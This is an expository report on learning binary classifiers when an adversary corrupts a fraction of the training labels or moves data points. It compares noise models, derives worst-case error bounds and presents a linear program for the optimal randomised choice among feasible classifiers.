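# Learning a binary classifier from maliciously corrupted labels and moved data points: worst-case error bounds and optimal strategies

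## What is the learner's problem, and what may the adversary change?

A learner wants a rule that sorts objects into two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, and has a collection of labelled examples to work from. An adversary has corrupted a fraction η of the examples, called the noise level, by changing labels or replacing whole examples, and the learner cannot see which ones are false. The aim is to find which rule the learner should choose, which corruption is most damaging, and how much error is unavoidable at each noise level.

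The adversary is a way of reasoning about the worst case and need not exist. A guarantee that holds against every possible corruption of a fraction η of the data also covers broken sensors and careless annotators, as long as they corrupt no more than that fraction. In *Learning in the Limit with Adversarial Disturbances* (2008), Caramanis and Mannor state explicitly that their learner does not assume the noise has any particular aim. They add that one can also treat η as a design parameter, the amount of corruption that the learner is meant to withstand.

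In this problem, the adversary corrupts the training data, and the learner's error is measured on clean data. A separate literature studies evasion attacks, better known as adversarial examples, in which the attacker perturbs the inputs to an already trained classifier. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes the two kinds of attack by whether they occur during training.

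### Rules, error and two thresholds on a line

The vocabulary comes from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984 and that *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes. A classifier is a function that gives every possible object, or point, one of two labels, + or −. One classifier, the true rule, gives every point its correct label. The learner does not know the true rule but knows a class of classifiers that contains it. Points are drawn at random from a location distribution, which describes where they fall and ignores their labels. A PAC learner must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε, for small numbers δ and ε set in advance.

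Error has a geometric meaning. Write μ for the location distribution and t for the true rule. The error of a classifier h is

error(h) = μ{x : h(x) ≠ t(x)},

the probability that a fresh point lands where h and t give different labels. The set in braces is the disagreement region of h and t, so the error of a classifier is the mass of a region.

Most of what follows uses a small example from Caramanis and Mannor. Points are spread uniformly on the line from −5 to 5. Classifier h₁ labels everything from 0 upwards +, and h₂ labels everything from 1 upwards +. They disagree only on the interval from 0 to 1, which holds 10% of the probability mass, so if either classifier is the true rule, the other has error 10%.

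The richness of a class also matters. It is usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of all thresholds on the line with + on the right has VC dimension 1, because it can give a single point either label but, given two points, can never label the left one + and the right one −. The VC dimension governs how many examples a learner needs before the frequencies in its sample are close to the true probabilities for every classifier in the class at once. With unlimited computing time, a class is learnable from clean data exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

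Total variation distance measures how much an adversary has changed a distribution. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, and it equals the mass that one must alter to turn one distribution into the other. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mass as the smallest achievable probability that two examples differ, when one is drawn from each distribution and the draws may be correlated in any way. Suppose that h₁ is the true rule and the adversary relabels everything between 0 and ½ as −. The event "a point between 0 and ½ with label −" rises from probability zero to 5%. The total variation distance between the clean and corrupted data is 5%, and an adversary needs a noise level of at least 5% to make this change.

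That corruption is damaging because the learner sees the same labels whichever rule is true. If h₁ is the true rule, the adversary flips the left half of the disputed interval to −. If h₂ is the true rule, it flips the right half to +. Either way the learner sees − on the left half and + on the right half, and more data of this kind doesn't help. Both classifiers belong to the feasible set, the set of classifiers that could be the true rule given the observed data and η. A learner who commits to one of them risks an error of 10%, while one who chooses between them with a fair coin has an expected error of 5% whichever is true. If η is below 5%, the learner can discard the false rule, because the true rule contradicts at most η of the observed labels and the false one contradicts at least 10% − η, which is more than η.

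The coin toss is an example of what this report calls a proper mixture, which picks a classifier at random from the given class with fixed probabilities. Its error is the average of the classifiers' errors, weighted by those probabilities. An unrestricted randomised classifier can give each point its own probability of each label, even if no mixture of classifiers in the class produces those probabilities. For example, in a mixture of thresholds, the probability of + never decreases from left to right. A rule that labels points between 0 and 1 as + with probability 1, and points between 1 and 2 as + with probability ½, is therefore a randomised classifier but not a mixture of thresholds.

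The minimax error is the smallest error that a learner can guarantee against the worst corruption allowed. The main tool for finding it is von Neumann's minimax theorem, which *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) uses throughout. By this theorem, two games have the same value when both sides play optimally. In the first, the learner commits to a randomised classifier and an opponent then picks the worst true rule. In the second, the opponent commits to odds over the possible true rules and the learner then picks the best reply. In the threshold example, the opponent can choose even odds. Any classifier then mislabels each disputed point with probability ½, for an expected error of 5%, so the coin toss is optimal. The theorem also helps to prove that good classifiers exist, since finding a good reply to known odds is usually easier than finding one classifier that is good against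 every possible true rule.

### Handing the learner a distribution instead of a sample

A learner with a finite sample can go wrong because the adversary misled it or because the sample is too small or unrepresentative. Caramanis and Mannor remove the second cause by letting the sample become infinitely large, so their learner receives a whole probability distribution over labelled points instead of a list of examples. This distribution has three parts: the share λ of points labelled +, the distribution μ₊ of those points, and the distribution μ₋ of the points labelled −. If h₁ is the true rule, the clean data have λ = ½, μ₊ uniform from 0 to 5, and μ₋ uniform from −5 to 0. The adversary replaces the clean triple with another at total variation distance at most η, and the learner sees only the replacement.

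With clean data, a learner in this position makes no error, because it can see the correct label of every region that has any mass. Any error at noise level η is therefore due to corruption alone. Working in the limit loses little, since error bounds for finite samples typically separate the error due to corruption from the error due to limited data. Blanc's guarantees, for example, consist of a term that depends only on η and an excess ε that shrinks as the sample grows, at a rate that depends on the VC dimension.

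The learner knows η and which kind of adversary it faces. Caramanis and Mannor consider knowing η indispensable in a worst-case analysis. Without it, the learner would have to allow that the adversary changed everything, so every classifier in the class would be feasible and the data would be useless. They also assume the class is finite, to avoid technicalities.

### Corruption of labels only

The weaker of the two adversaries is flip-only, meaning it can change labels but cannot move points. It may replace the clean distribution with any distribution within total variation distance η that has the same location distribution. The learner therefore sees the true location distribution and can compute the mass of any region where two classifiers disagree.

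Agnostic noise is the finite-sample version of the flip-only adversary, and becomes equivalent to it as the sample size goes to infinity. The adversary first fixes a labelling function f, possibly randomised, that differs from the true rule with probability at most η. The learner then receives independent points drawn from the location distribution and labelled by f.

Some papers on agnostic learning measure the error of the learner's classifier against the corrupted function f, and others measure it against the true rule. Blanc presents both measures, and confusing them leads to bounds that seem to contradict one another. In the threshold example at η = 5%, h₁ and h₂ each disagree with f on exactly 5% of the mass, so they are equally good when measured against f. Measured against the true rule, one has error zero and the other 10%. This report is concerned throughout with error against the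 true rule, because f is a product of the tampering.

Under nasty classification noise, the adversary can react to the sample, unlike one that commits to f in advance. It inspects all n clean examples and then chooses which labels to flip. The number it may flip follows a binomial distribution with parameters n and η. The adversary can arrange for this number to be larger on samples where flips do the most harm, provided that the number's overall distribution stays binomial.

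### Why random label noise is different

Wrong labels do not by themselves cause lasting error. In the model of Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, every label flips independently with the same probability η, below one half. A classifier h then contradicts an observed label in two cases. Either the label is clean and h is wrong, which has probability (1 − η) · error(h), or the label has flipped and h is right, which has probability η · (1 − error(h)). The sum is

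observed disagreement of h = η + (1 − 2η) · error(h).

Since 1 − 2η is positive, ranking classifiers by observed disagreement gives the same order as ranking them by true error, although the noise raises every classifier's score and shrinks the differences between them. The learner can therefore use the minimum-disagreement rule, also called empirical risk minimisation, which picks the classifier in the class that contradicts the fewest observed labels.

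In the threshold example, if h₁ is true and 10% of the labels are flipped at random, h₁ contradicts 10% of the labels and h₂ contradicts 18%. The noise shrinks the gap from ten percentage points to eight, which a moderately large sample will still reveal. A flip-only adversary that can corrupt the same fraction of labels can flip every label between 0 and 1. Then h₁ contradicts 10% of the labels and h₂ contradicts none, so more data only makes the wrong classifier look better supported.

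The cost of random label noise is thus a matter of sample size. For a finite class, Diochnos gives a sufficient number of examples,

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. At η = 10% this asks for about one and a half times as many examples as the same formula at η = 0, and at η = 40% for twenty-five times as many. The error target ε can still be as small as one likes.

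This case differs from the adversarial ones mostly because no adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. Diochnos also treats an intermediate model, malicious classification noise, in which a coin flip determines whether the adversary may touch each example, and the adversary then decides whether to flip the label. The minimum-disagreement rule still works at any noise rate below one half, with the sample size just given, because the adversary can do no more harm to it than random noise does. If the adversary flips every label it may touch, the result is ordinary random noise. Its only other option is to leave some of those labels correct. Each label left correct removes one disagreement from the true rule's count and at most one from any rival's, so the true rule keeps any lead it had under random noise.

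The adversary can do more harm if it chooses where to flip labels. In another example from the same chapter, the points are long strings of bits, all equally likely, and the classifiers are the rules whose label depends only on how many ones a string contains. Strings with the same number of ones form a layer. The adversary selects layers with a total probability of just over ε and flips slightly more than half of the labels in each. The minimum-disagreement rule predicts the majority label in every layer, so it mislabels every string in the selected layers and its error is at least ε. The adversary has flipped only slightly more than a fraction ε/2 of all labels. The same number of flips spread evenly over all the strings would have done no lasting harm.

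### Corruption of whole examples

An adversary that can also invent or move points has more ways to do damage. Models of this adversary differ in whether it can remove genuine examples.

The simplest model is Huber contamination, which comes from robust statistics. The adversary fixes an outlier distribution, which can be any distribution over labelled points. Each example the learner receives is drawn from the true distribution with probability 1 − η and from the outlier distribution with probability η.

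Malicious noise allows the adversary to be adaptive. Examples arrive one at a time, and each is independently corrupted with probability η. For a corrupted example, the adversary supplies any point with any label, knowing everything that has come before but nothing that will come after. This adversary can reproduce Huber contamination by drawing its examples from the outlier distribution, so learning under malicious noise is at least as hard. Blanc and colleagues also define a strong version, in which the adversary sees the whole clean sample and which examples it can replace before choosing any replacements.

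In all of these, the adversary in effect only adds examples. Examples disappear at random, so the clean ones that remain are still a fair sample of the true distribution. At a noise level of 10%, the disputed interval in the threshold example still contributes correctly labelled points with a total mass of at least 9% (nine tenths of its original 10%). To make h₁ and h₂ indistinguishable, the adversary must match those points with an equal mass of points bearing the opposite label. It can do this only at noise levels of at least 1/11, or about 9.1%, whereas the flip-only adversary could do it at 5%.

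The move-and-flip adversary of Caramanis and Mannor can remove points as well as add them. It may turn the clean distribution of labelled points into any distribution within total variation distance η, with no restriction on where the points lie. When the learner works from samples, this model is called total-variation noise. The adversary commits to a corrupted distribution, and the learner receives independent draws from it. If η is 10%, this adversary can empty the interval where h₁ and h₂ disagree by moving all of its points elsewhere. If h₁ is true and the adversary moves those points to between 1 and 5, keeping their + labels, both h₁ and h₂ fit the data perfectly and the learner cannot tell which is true.

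*PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) introduced the nasty noise model. Nature draws n clean examples, and the adversary reads them all, chooses which to remove and replaces them with the same number of arbitrary examples. The adversary also knows the true rule, the location distribution and the learning algorithm. The number of replacements is usually binomial, as in nasty classification noise, which is nasty noise restricted to labels. A fixed-rate variant allows exactly ηn replacements, rounded down.

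### Ordering the models

The models differ in four ways: who picks the corrupted examples, whether the adversary can move points or only change labels, whether it sees the sample before acting, and whether the learner knows the distribution of point locations.

| Model | Who picks the corrupted examples? | What can change? | Does the adversary see the sample first? | Does the learner know the location distribution? |
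|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance | Labels (always flipped) | There is no adversary | Yes, from the points |
| Malicious classification noise | Chance | Labels | Earlier examples only | Yes, from the points |
| Flip-only, or agnostic noise | Adversary | Labels | No | Yes, from the points |
| Nasty classification noise | Adversary | Labels | Yes | Yes, from the points |
| Huber contamination | Chance | Points and labels | No | Only from outside |
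| Malicious noise | Chance | Points and labels | Earlier examples only | Only from outside |
| Move-and-flip, or total-variation noise | Adversary | Points and labels | No | Only from outside |
| Nasty noise | Adversary | Points and labels | Yes | Only from outside |

At a given η, the nasty-noise adversary can reproduce anything the others would do, so a learner that withstands nasty noise withstands them all. The other models are only partially ordered. Random label noise is a special case of agnostic noise, which is a special case of total-variation noise. Huber contamination is a special case of both malicious noise and total-variation noise. But flip-only and malicious adversaries are not comparable. A malicious adversary can't concentrate its whole budget on one region, as a flip-only adversary can, because coin tosses determine which examples it may corrupt. It can, however, add points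 where the clean distribution has none, while a flip-only adversary can change only labels.

Seeing the sample first can give the adversary a large advantage when the sample is small, but it helps much less when data are plentiful. Blanc and colleagues rely on a theorem of Blanc and Valiant, which shows that if the learner collects a polynomially larger sample and runs its algorithm on a random part of it, an adversary that inspects everything can do almost no more harm than one that commits in advance. This is because the adversary does not know which part the learner will use. The difference between the two adversaries can therefore be ignored in the infinite-data limit, where nasty classification noise becomes flip-only corruption and nasty noise becomes move-and-flip corruption.

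Knowing the location distribution matters more when the adversary can move points. If the adversary changes only labels, the points are genuine, and the learner can estimate the distribution from them as closely as the sample size allows. If the adversary can move points, the learner must either get the distribution from another source (the fixed-distribution setting) or do without it (the distribution-independent setting).

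In the threshold example, suppose h₁ is true, η is 10%, and the adversary flips every label between 0 and 1. If the learner knows that the adversary can only flip labels, it can tell that this interval has weight 10%. If the adversary could also have moved points, the learner can't determine the weight from the same data. If h₁ is true, the points that contradict it may have come from anywhere, so the interval's true weight is between 0 and 10%. If h₂ is true, every label is correct, but the adversary may have used its budget to move points into or out of the interval, so the true weight is between 0 and 20%. The learner must therefore guard against a range of location distributions as well as a set of classifiers, and Blanc proves that under nasty noise, not knowing the location distribution raises the smallest achievable error.

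Diochnos uses "noise" only for models in which chance selects the examples that may be corrupted, and classifies nasty noise as a poisoning attack because its adversary chooses which ones to corrupt. Most of the literature on learning theory calls both kinds of model noise.

### Where the models came from

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, a year after the PAC model, which originally assumed that every label was correct. Angluin and Laird then studied random label noise and showed that a learner can cope with error rates up to one half. In 1993, Kearns and Li established the basic limits for malicious noise, including an upper bound on the noise rate that any learner can tolerate for a given target error. Agnostic learning dates from the same period. In 2002, Bshouty and colleagues introduced nasty noise, which generalised the earlier models by letting the adversary choose which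 examples to corrupt.

Most of this work concerned guarantees made in advance about how many examples suffice and how large the error can be on the least favourable source of data. Caramanis and Mannor objected in 2008 that it had not fully answered the more practical question of what a learner should do with the particular corrupted data it has. They set aside the question of how many examples suffice, allowed η to be large enough that some error is inevitable in all but trivial problems, and fixed the location distribution instead of searching for the worst one. Their learner works out which classifiers are still feasible and chooses the mixture of them with the smallest worst-case error.

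## How well can a single fixed classifier do?

The mixture that Caramanis and Mannor's learner outputs is a randomised classifier. Most earlier work required a fixed, or deterministic, classifier, which always gives the same point the same label. At noise level η, the smallest error it can guarantee is η/(1 − η) under malicious noise, where the adversary may corrupt only randomly selected examples, and 2η when the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt. At a noise level of 10%, these are 11.1% and 20%.

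The learner may use randomness to choose its classifier, but the guarantee must hold with high probability for the classifier it chooses. Choosing between two rules with a single coin toss therefore does not help. If the rules disagree on 10% of the probability mass and one of them is correct, half the time the learner picks the other, which is wrong on 10% of fresh points.

### Two rules and one heavy point

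The lower bounds use a technique that Kearns and Li call the method of induced distributions in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. The adversary chooses its corruption so that the learner's data follow the same distribution whichever of several rules is true. Diochnos gives a short version of the argument that needs only two points.

Let c₁ and c₂ be rules in the class that agree on a point u and disagree on a point v. Say that both label u as +, while c₁ labels v as + and c₂ labels it as −. The location distribution puts mass ε on v and the remaining 1 − ε on u. Whenever the malicious adversary gets an example to corrupt, it supplies v with the wrong label. The learner then receives

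- u with label +, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
- v with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- v with the wrong label, with probability η.

The last two probabilities are equal when (1 − η)ε = η, or ε = η/(1 − η). At that value, v appears with each label equally often whether c₁ or c₂ is true, so a larger sample doesn't help distinguish them. A fixed classifier must give v one label, and if that label is wrong, its error is at least ε. If a learner labels v correctly with probability 90% when c₁ is true, it labels v wrongly with probability 90% when c₂ is true, because its data has the same distribution in both cases.

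Solving the same equation for η gives Kearns and Li's version of the result, that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if the malicious noise level is ε/(1 + ε) or higher. For a target error of 10%, the limit is 1/11, as in the earlier threshold example. More noise never makes the problem easier, because the adversary can supply honest examples in place of any corruptions it doesn't need.

Kearns and Li's own proof is slightly more complicated because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately and must have an error below ε on each kind. Their construction therefore uses four points: two on which the rules disagree, in opposite directions, one that both label +, and one that both label −. It gives the same limit. They also remark that all their results hold for classifiers that toss coins when they label a point. This argument does not extend to such classifiers,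 because one that tosses a fair coin at each disputed point has an expected error of only ε/2 under either rule.

### When the adversary picks the examples

An adversary that chooses which examples to corrupt can make a heavier point ambiguous. If v has mass 2η and the adversary flips its label half of the time, the adversary changes a fraction η of the data, and v again appears with each label equally often under both rules. A fixed classifier that guesses v's label wrongly then has an error of 2η. The bound comes from Bshouty and colleagues' work on nasty noise, first presented at a conference in 1999.

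The adversary in this argument changes only labels, so the bound applies to the flip-only adversary as well as to the stronger ones that can move points. The bound still holds if the learner knows the location distribution, because that distribution is the same under both rules. The construction also meets the nasty-noise model's requirement that the number of corrupted examples be binomial with parameters n and η, because each example lands on v with probability 2η and then has its label flipped with probability ½.

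Independent coin tosses at a single point v are enough to do this damage, because they bring the flip rate there to one half. Diochnos describes a milder model, Massart noise, in which the flip rate may vary from point to point but must stay below a bound that is less than one half. The correct label is then the more common one at every point, so the true rule contradicts the fewest labels and can be identified with enough data.

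Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. In their model, a point's true label may be random, and the probability of a flip depends on both the point and its true label. They prove that the worst-case error on clean data cannot fall below a constant multiple of the average noise rate. This holds even if few points have a nearly random true label and some points have a certain one, two assumptions that are common in work on milder noise. They conclude that a learner needs either some clean examples or strong assumptions about the data.

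### Why the minimum-disagreement rule reaches both bounds

To prove the matching upper bounds, let t be the true rule, h the classifier that the minimum-disagreement rule picks, and e the error of h. On clean data, t matches every label, and h mislabels exactly the region where it disagrees with t, which has probability mass e.

Under malicious noise, chance removes a fraction η of the clean data without regard to where it lies. The disagreement region keeps clean examples with a mass of (1 − η)e, so h contradicts at least that much of what the learner sees. The true rule contradicts only corrupted examples, which have mass η at most. Since h contradicts no more labels than t does,

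(1 − η)e ≤ η, and so e ≤ η/(1 − η).

If the adversary picks the examples, it can spend its whole budget inside the disagreement region. It can relabel or remove a mass η of the clean examples there, but h still contradicts the remaining e − η. The true rule again contradicts at most η, so

e − η ≤ η, and so e ≤ 2η.

The second calculation applies to moved points as well as flipped labels, because it uses only the clean examples that the adversary leaves unchanged. Both bounds are slightly larger for a finite sample, but the difference shrinks as the sample grows if the class has finite VC dimension.

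The learner can follow this rule without knowing η, the location distribution, or which of these adversaries it faces. Blanc points out that, among learners with deterministic output, the same rule is optimal for malicious, nasty and agnostic noise. It also always outputs a member of the original class. Its main drawback is that finding the classifier with the fewest disagreements can take impractically long.

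A classifier that comes close to minimizing contradictions with the data does nearly as well as the exact minimizer. If h contradicts a fraction s more of the data than the best classifier in the class, the same counting gives an error of at most (η + s)/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η + s when the adversary picks the examples. Kearns and Li prove a similar guarantee with looser constants. If η is below ε/4, any classifier that contradicts at most ε/2 of a large enough sample has an error below ε. At a noise level of 10%, their condition allows only error targets above 40%, while the exact minimum achieves 11.1%.

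Im and Grigas show that when only the labels are corrupted, choosing the classifier that disagrees least with the noisy labels adds error on clean data at most proportional to the amount of noise. Together with their lower bound, this means that no other method can improve on the guarantee by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

### Where the near-doubling comes from

With 1,000 examples and a malicious noise level of 10%, the adversary controls 100 examples and the other 900 are clean, ignoring random fluctuations. If v has a true mass of 11.1%, 100 of the clean examples fall on v and 800 on u. The adversary places its 100 examples on v with the wrong label, so the learner receives 800 examples of u and 200 of v, with half of the latter labeled correctly.

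Now suppose that the adversary picks which examples to corrupt and that v has a true mass of 20%. Of the 1,000 clean examples, 200 fall on v, and the adversary flips the labels of 100 of them. The learner again sees 800 examples of u and 200 of v, with v's labels evenly split. In both cases a fixed classifier risks mislabeling v, but v accounts for 11.1% of fresh points in the first case and 20% in the second.

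The bounds differ because the malicious adversary can only add wrong labels at v, and it needs one to cancel each clean example there. An adversary that picks its targets can turn a correct label into a wrong one, which removes an example that supports the true rule and adds one against it, so each change has almost twice the effect. The ratio of the two bounds is 2(1 − η), which is 1.8 at a noise level of 10% and approaches 2 as the noise level falls. It is slightly less than 2 because malicious noise also destroys some clean examples at v, though only at random.

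A general conversion between the two models leads to the same doubling. Blanc and colleagues prove that a learner with error τ under malicious noise can be turned into one with error about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, provided the original learner works for every location distribution. The formula comes from splitting the clean data into the part that the nasty adversary removes, with mass η, and the part that survives, with mass 1 − η. If one treats the survivors as the clean distribution, the adversary has only added examples to it, so the learner's error on the survivors is about τ. The learner may be wrong everywhere on the removed part. Substituting τ = η/(1 − η) gives η + η = 2η.

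In the numerical example, 100 of the 900 survivors are correctly labelled examples of v. A classifier that mislabels v is wrong on these and on the 100 examples whose labels the adversary flipped. Each group makes up 10% of the original clean data. The learner must work for every location distribution, which is important here because the adversary has shaped the distribution of the survivors by choosing what to remove.

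### What the lower bounds require

The class must contain two rules that agree on at least one point and disagree on at least one other. Diochnos calls such a class distinct. Kearns and Li use the same word for a stricter condition, under which two rules in the class must allow the four points used in their construction. The point of agreement is needed to hold the rest of the probability mass. If a class contains only a rule that labels everything + and a rule that labels everything −, the two disagree everywhere, so at any noise level below one half the majority label identifies the true rule and the learner makes no error. Nearly all classes of practical interest meet the weaker condition.

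Diochnos gives an example with conjunctions, rules that require every feature on a list. Let c₁ require the first n − 1 of n features and c₂ require all n. Both label an object with all n features as +. They disagree on an object that lacks only the last feature, and this object can serve as v.

The other requirement is that v be heavy, meaning that this single point carries a substantial share of the probability mass. A dataset would then contain many copies of the point, which can happen when the features are few and coarse. Without heavy points, a fixed classifier may achieve error well below 2η, but the minimum-disagreement rule does not necessarily find that classifier.

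The thresholds from the previous section illustrate this. Points are uniform from −5 to 5, the class contains every threshold with + on the right, and η is 10%. Suppose the true threshold is 0 and the adversary flips every label between 1 and 2. The thresholds at 0 and 2 each disagree with 10% of the observed labels, and every other threshold disagrees with more. If the minimum-disagreement rule breaks the tie in favour of 2, its error is 20%, the full 2η, even though no single point has any mass. The threshold at 1 would have been safer. The rule never selects it because it disagrees with 20% of the observed labels, but it differs from each of the two candidates on only 10% of the mass, so its error is η whichever is true. No such middle option exists when the candidates differ only on a single heavy point, because a fixed classifier must give that point one label and is wrong on all of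 its mass if the other candidate is true.

Blanc shows that a compromise is always available when no point is heavy, by converting a randomised classifier into a fixed one. Suppose that the randomised classifier gives each point x the label + with some probability. The learner tosses a suitably weighted coin once for each point and records the result as that point's permanent label. The expected error of the resulting fixed classifier equals the error of the randomised one. The actual error may differ, but it is a sum of many small independent contributions, one for each point, and deviations in such a sum largely cancel out. If no point has mass above p, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

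error(fixed) ≤ error(randomised) + O(√(p ln(1/δ))).

If no single point has mass greater than p, the standard deviation of the fixed classifier's error is at most ½√p. For p = 1/10,000, that is at most half a percentage point. A point with mass 20% is decided by a single toss, so it contributes an error of either 0 or 20%.

Blanc's procedure computes the tosses from a short random seed, so the learner does not need to store a separate toss for every possible point. Any small group of these tosses is independent, which is enough for the bound. The resulting classifier may alternate erratically between labels on neighbouring points, and it will usually lie outside the original class. But it is deterministic, and up to the rounding term it is as accurate as the randomised classifier it came from. So when there are no heavy points, fixed classifiers can also achieve any improvement that randomising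 brings, up to that term.

Blanc considers the lower bound unsatisfactory partly for this reason, and adds that in practice a learner could memorise the labels of heavy points. Memorising the observed labels would not defeat the adversary described above, because those labels are evenly split, and someone would have to establish the correct label by other means. This is usually easy for one or a few points, so the 2η bound matters most where no trusted source of labels exists.

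### Error against the corrupted labels

The bound here on the error of the minimum-disagreement rule is 2η. Some work on agnostic noise gives η instead, because it measures error against the corrupted labelling f rather than the true rule t.

When error is measured against f, the classifier h in the class that disagrees with f least has error at most η, because the true rule is also in the class and disagrees with f on a mass of at most η. No learner can guarantee a lower error. If f labels a point of mass 2η by tossing a fair coin, any prediction at that point is wrong half the time, which gives an error of η. Blanc notes that the minimum-disagreement rule is therefore already optimal by this measure, and that randomising the output brings no benefit.

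To get from one measure to the other, note that h can differ from t only where h differs from f or f differs from t. Hence

error of h against t ≤ (error of h against f) + (error of f against t) ≤ η + η.

The heavy-point example attains this limit. The same inequality applies to agnostic guarantees, which typically bound a classifier's error against f by the error of the best classifier in the class plus some small α. If the true rule is in the class and the adversary has altered at most a fraction η of the labels, the classifier's error is at most η + α on the corrupted labels, with the weaker bound of 2η + α on the correct ones.

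## How should the learner choose when only labels can be flipped?

When an adversary flips labels, a learner that must commit to one fixed classifier cannot in general guarantee an error below 2η. A learner that picks its classifier at random can do better, and Caramanis and Mannor show how to find the best probabilities when it must pick from a finite class H. The learner lists the classifiers that could be the true rule, measures how far apart they are, and then solves a linear program for the probabilities.

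### From corrupted labels to a linear program

Write h(+) and h(−) for the regions that a classifier h labels + and −, and put hats on the quantities that the learner observes: λ̂ is the observed share of + labels, and μ̂₊ and μ̂₋ are the observed distributions of the points labelled + and −. The feasible set is

F = {h in H : λ̂ μ̂₊(h(−)) + (1 − λ̂) μ̂₋(h(+)) ≤ η}.

The first term is the mass of points with an observed + that h labels −, and the second is the mass of points with an observed − that h labels +. Their sum is the share of the data that h contradicts. The true rule always belongs to F, because it contradicts only the labels that the adversary flipped. Any h in F could be the true rule, since the adversary could have produced the observed data by flipping exactly the labels that h contradicts. Learning theorists also call F the version space.

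The learner next computes the mass of the disagreement region for every pair of classifiers in F = {h₁, …, h_k}:

dᵢⱼ = μ{x : hᵢ(x) ≠ hⱼ(x)}.

It can do this exactly, because the adversary has not touched the points.

Now suppose the learner picks hᵢ with probability αᵢ. If hⱼ is the true rule, the expected error is the sum of αᵢdᵢⱼ over all i. The learner does not know which hⱼ is true, so it looks for the weights that make the largest of these k sums as small as possible:

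minimise u
subject to u ≥ Σᵢ αᵢdᵢⱼ for every j = 1, …, k,
Σᵢ αᵢ = 1, and αᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Each of the first k inequalities corresponds to one candidate for the true rule. The smallest possible u is the error the learner can guarantee with a mixture of feasible classifiers.

Assuming that H is finite is only a mild restriction here. Caramanis and Mannor suggest thinning an infinite class by eliminating classifiers that are close to one another under the observed distribution. An adversary that can only flip labels doesn't change these distances, so the learner can bound the error that thinning adds. If every feasible classifier lies within γ of one that the learner keeps, the error is at most γ above the value of the program for the kept classifiers. For thresholds on the line from −5 to 5, with points spread uniformly, keeping 51 thresholds spaced 0.2 apart gives a γ of 1%.

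### Two candidates

With two feasible classifiers at distance d, the program has the constraints u ≥ α₂d and u ≥ α₁d. The best weights are both ½, which guarantees an error of at most d/2. Each observed label in the disagreement region contradicts one of the two classifiers, so both can be feasible only if d ≤ 2η. The error is therefore at most η, half the worst-case error of a fixed classifier.

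This guarantee is an average over the draw. If the learner tosses the coin again for each new point, its error rate over many points will be close to d/2 in the worst case.

The weights stay at ½ and ½ even when one classifier fits the data much better. Take the thresholds at 0 and 1 from the earlier example, which disagree on 10% of the mass, and let η be 10%. Suppose the threshold at 0 is true and the adversary changes nothing. The true classifier then agrees with every label, and the other disagrees with 10% of them, which is still within the limit. The learner chooses between them at random and has an expected error of 5%, where the minimum-disagreement rule would have made no error. But the same data would arise if the threshold at 1 were true and the adversary had flipped every label between 0 and 1, and then the minimum-disagreement rule would have an error of 10%. Choosing at random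 keeps the expected error at 5% in both cases.

The observed labels thus affect the mixture only by determining which classifiers are feasible. A learner with prior probabilities for the classifiers could instead minimise its expected error given the data. Caramanis and Mannor mention this extension but do not develop it.

### Unequal distances

Equal weights are not always best when there are more than two candidates. Let the class contain the thresholds at 0, 1 and 3, let η be 15%, and suppose that the learner observes − up to 1½ and + beyond it. The three thresholds contradict 15%, 5% and 15% of the labels, so all are feasible. Write α₀, α₁ and α₃ for their weights. In percentage points, the constraints are

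u ≥ 10α₁ + 30α₃ (if the threshold at 0 is true),
u ≥ 10α₀ + 20α₃ (if the threshold at 1 is true),
u ≥ 30α₀ + 20α₁ (if the threshold at 3 is true).

Adding the first and third inequalities gives 2u ≥ 30(α₀ + α₁ + α₃) = 30, so every mixture has a worst-case error of at least 15%. Choosing between the two outer thresholds with a fair coin achieves this bound, with an error of 15% whichever threshold is true. Weights of ¾ on the threshold at 1 and ¼ on the threshold at 3 have the same worst-case error, but the error is only 5% if the threshold at 1 is true. Equal weights on all three thresholds have a higher worst-case error of 16.7%, which occurs if the threshold at 3 is true.

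For given data, a classifier enters F when η reaches the share of labels it contradicts, and the same mixture remains optimal until another classifier enters. Caramanis and Mannor write that the optimal mixture approaches equal weights on all classifiers as η approaches 100%, but this is not true in general against a flip-only adversary. Once η is large enough for every classifier to be feasible, the program stops changing, and for the three thresholds in the example, equal weights are not among its solutions.

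### Three lines and the majority vote

In 1999, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proposed a strategy that either randomises between two classifiers that are far apart or takes a majority vote. Caramanis and Mannor argue against this strategy using an example with three straight lines.

Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven regions: a triangle, three regions along its sides, and three that touch it only at a corner. Each line, A, B or C, defines a classifier that assigns + to the side containing the triangle and − to the other side. The learner observes + labels in the triangle, − labels in the three corner regions, and no points elsewhere. Each corner region has mass η < ¼.

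| Region | Mass | A | B | C | Observed label | Majority of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1 − 3η | + | + | + | + | + |
| First corner | η | − | − | + | − | − |
| Second corner | η | − | + | − | − | − |
| Third corner | η | + | − | − | − | − |

Each classifier contradicts the observed labels in one corner region, so all three are feasible. Any two of them disagree on two corner regions, which have a total mass of 2η. A learner that commits to one classifier therefore risks an error of 2η. So does one that tosses a coin between A and B, because both are at distance 2η from C. A learner that picks one of the three uniformly at random is right with probability 1/3 and otherwise has an error of 2η, so its expected error is 4η/3. No other mixture guarantees a lower expected error, because if the true rule is equally likely to be A, B or C, each classifier, and therefore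 every mixture of them, has an expected error of 4η/3.

The majority vote has an error of η, although Caramanis and Mannor mistakenly put it at 2η as well. The majority label is − in all three corner regions. If A is the true rule, this label is right in the first two corners and wrong only in the third, so the error is η. By symmetry, the same holds if B or C is true. At a noise level of 10%, the error is 10% for the majority vote, 13.3% for the optimal mixture, and up to 20% for a single classifier.

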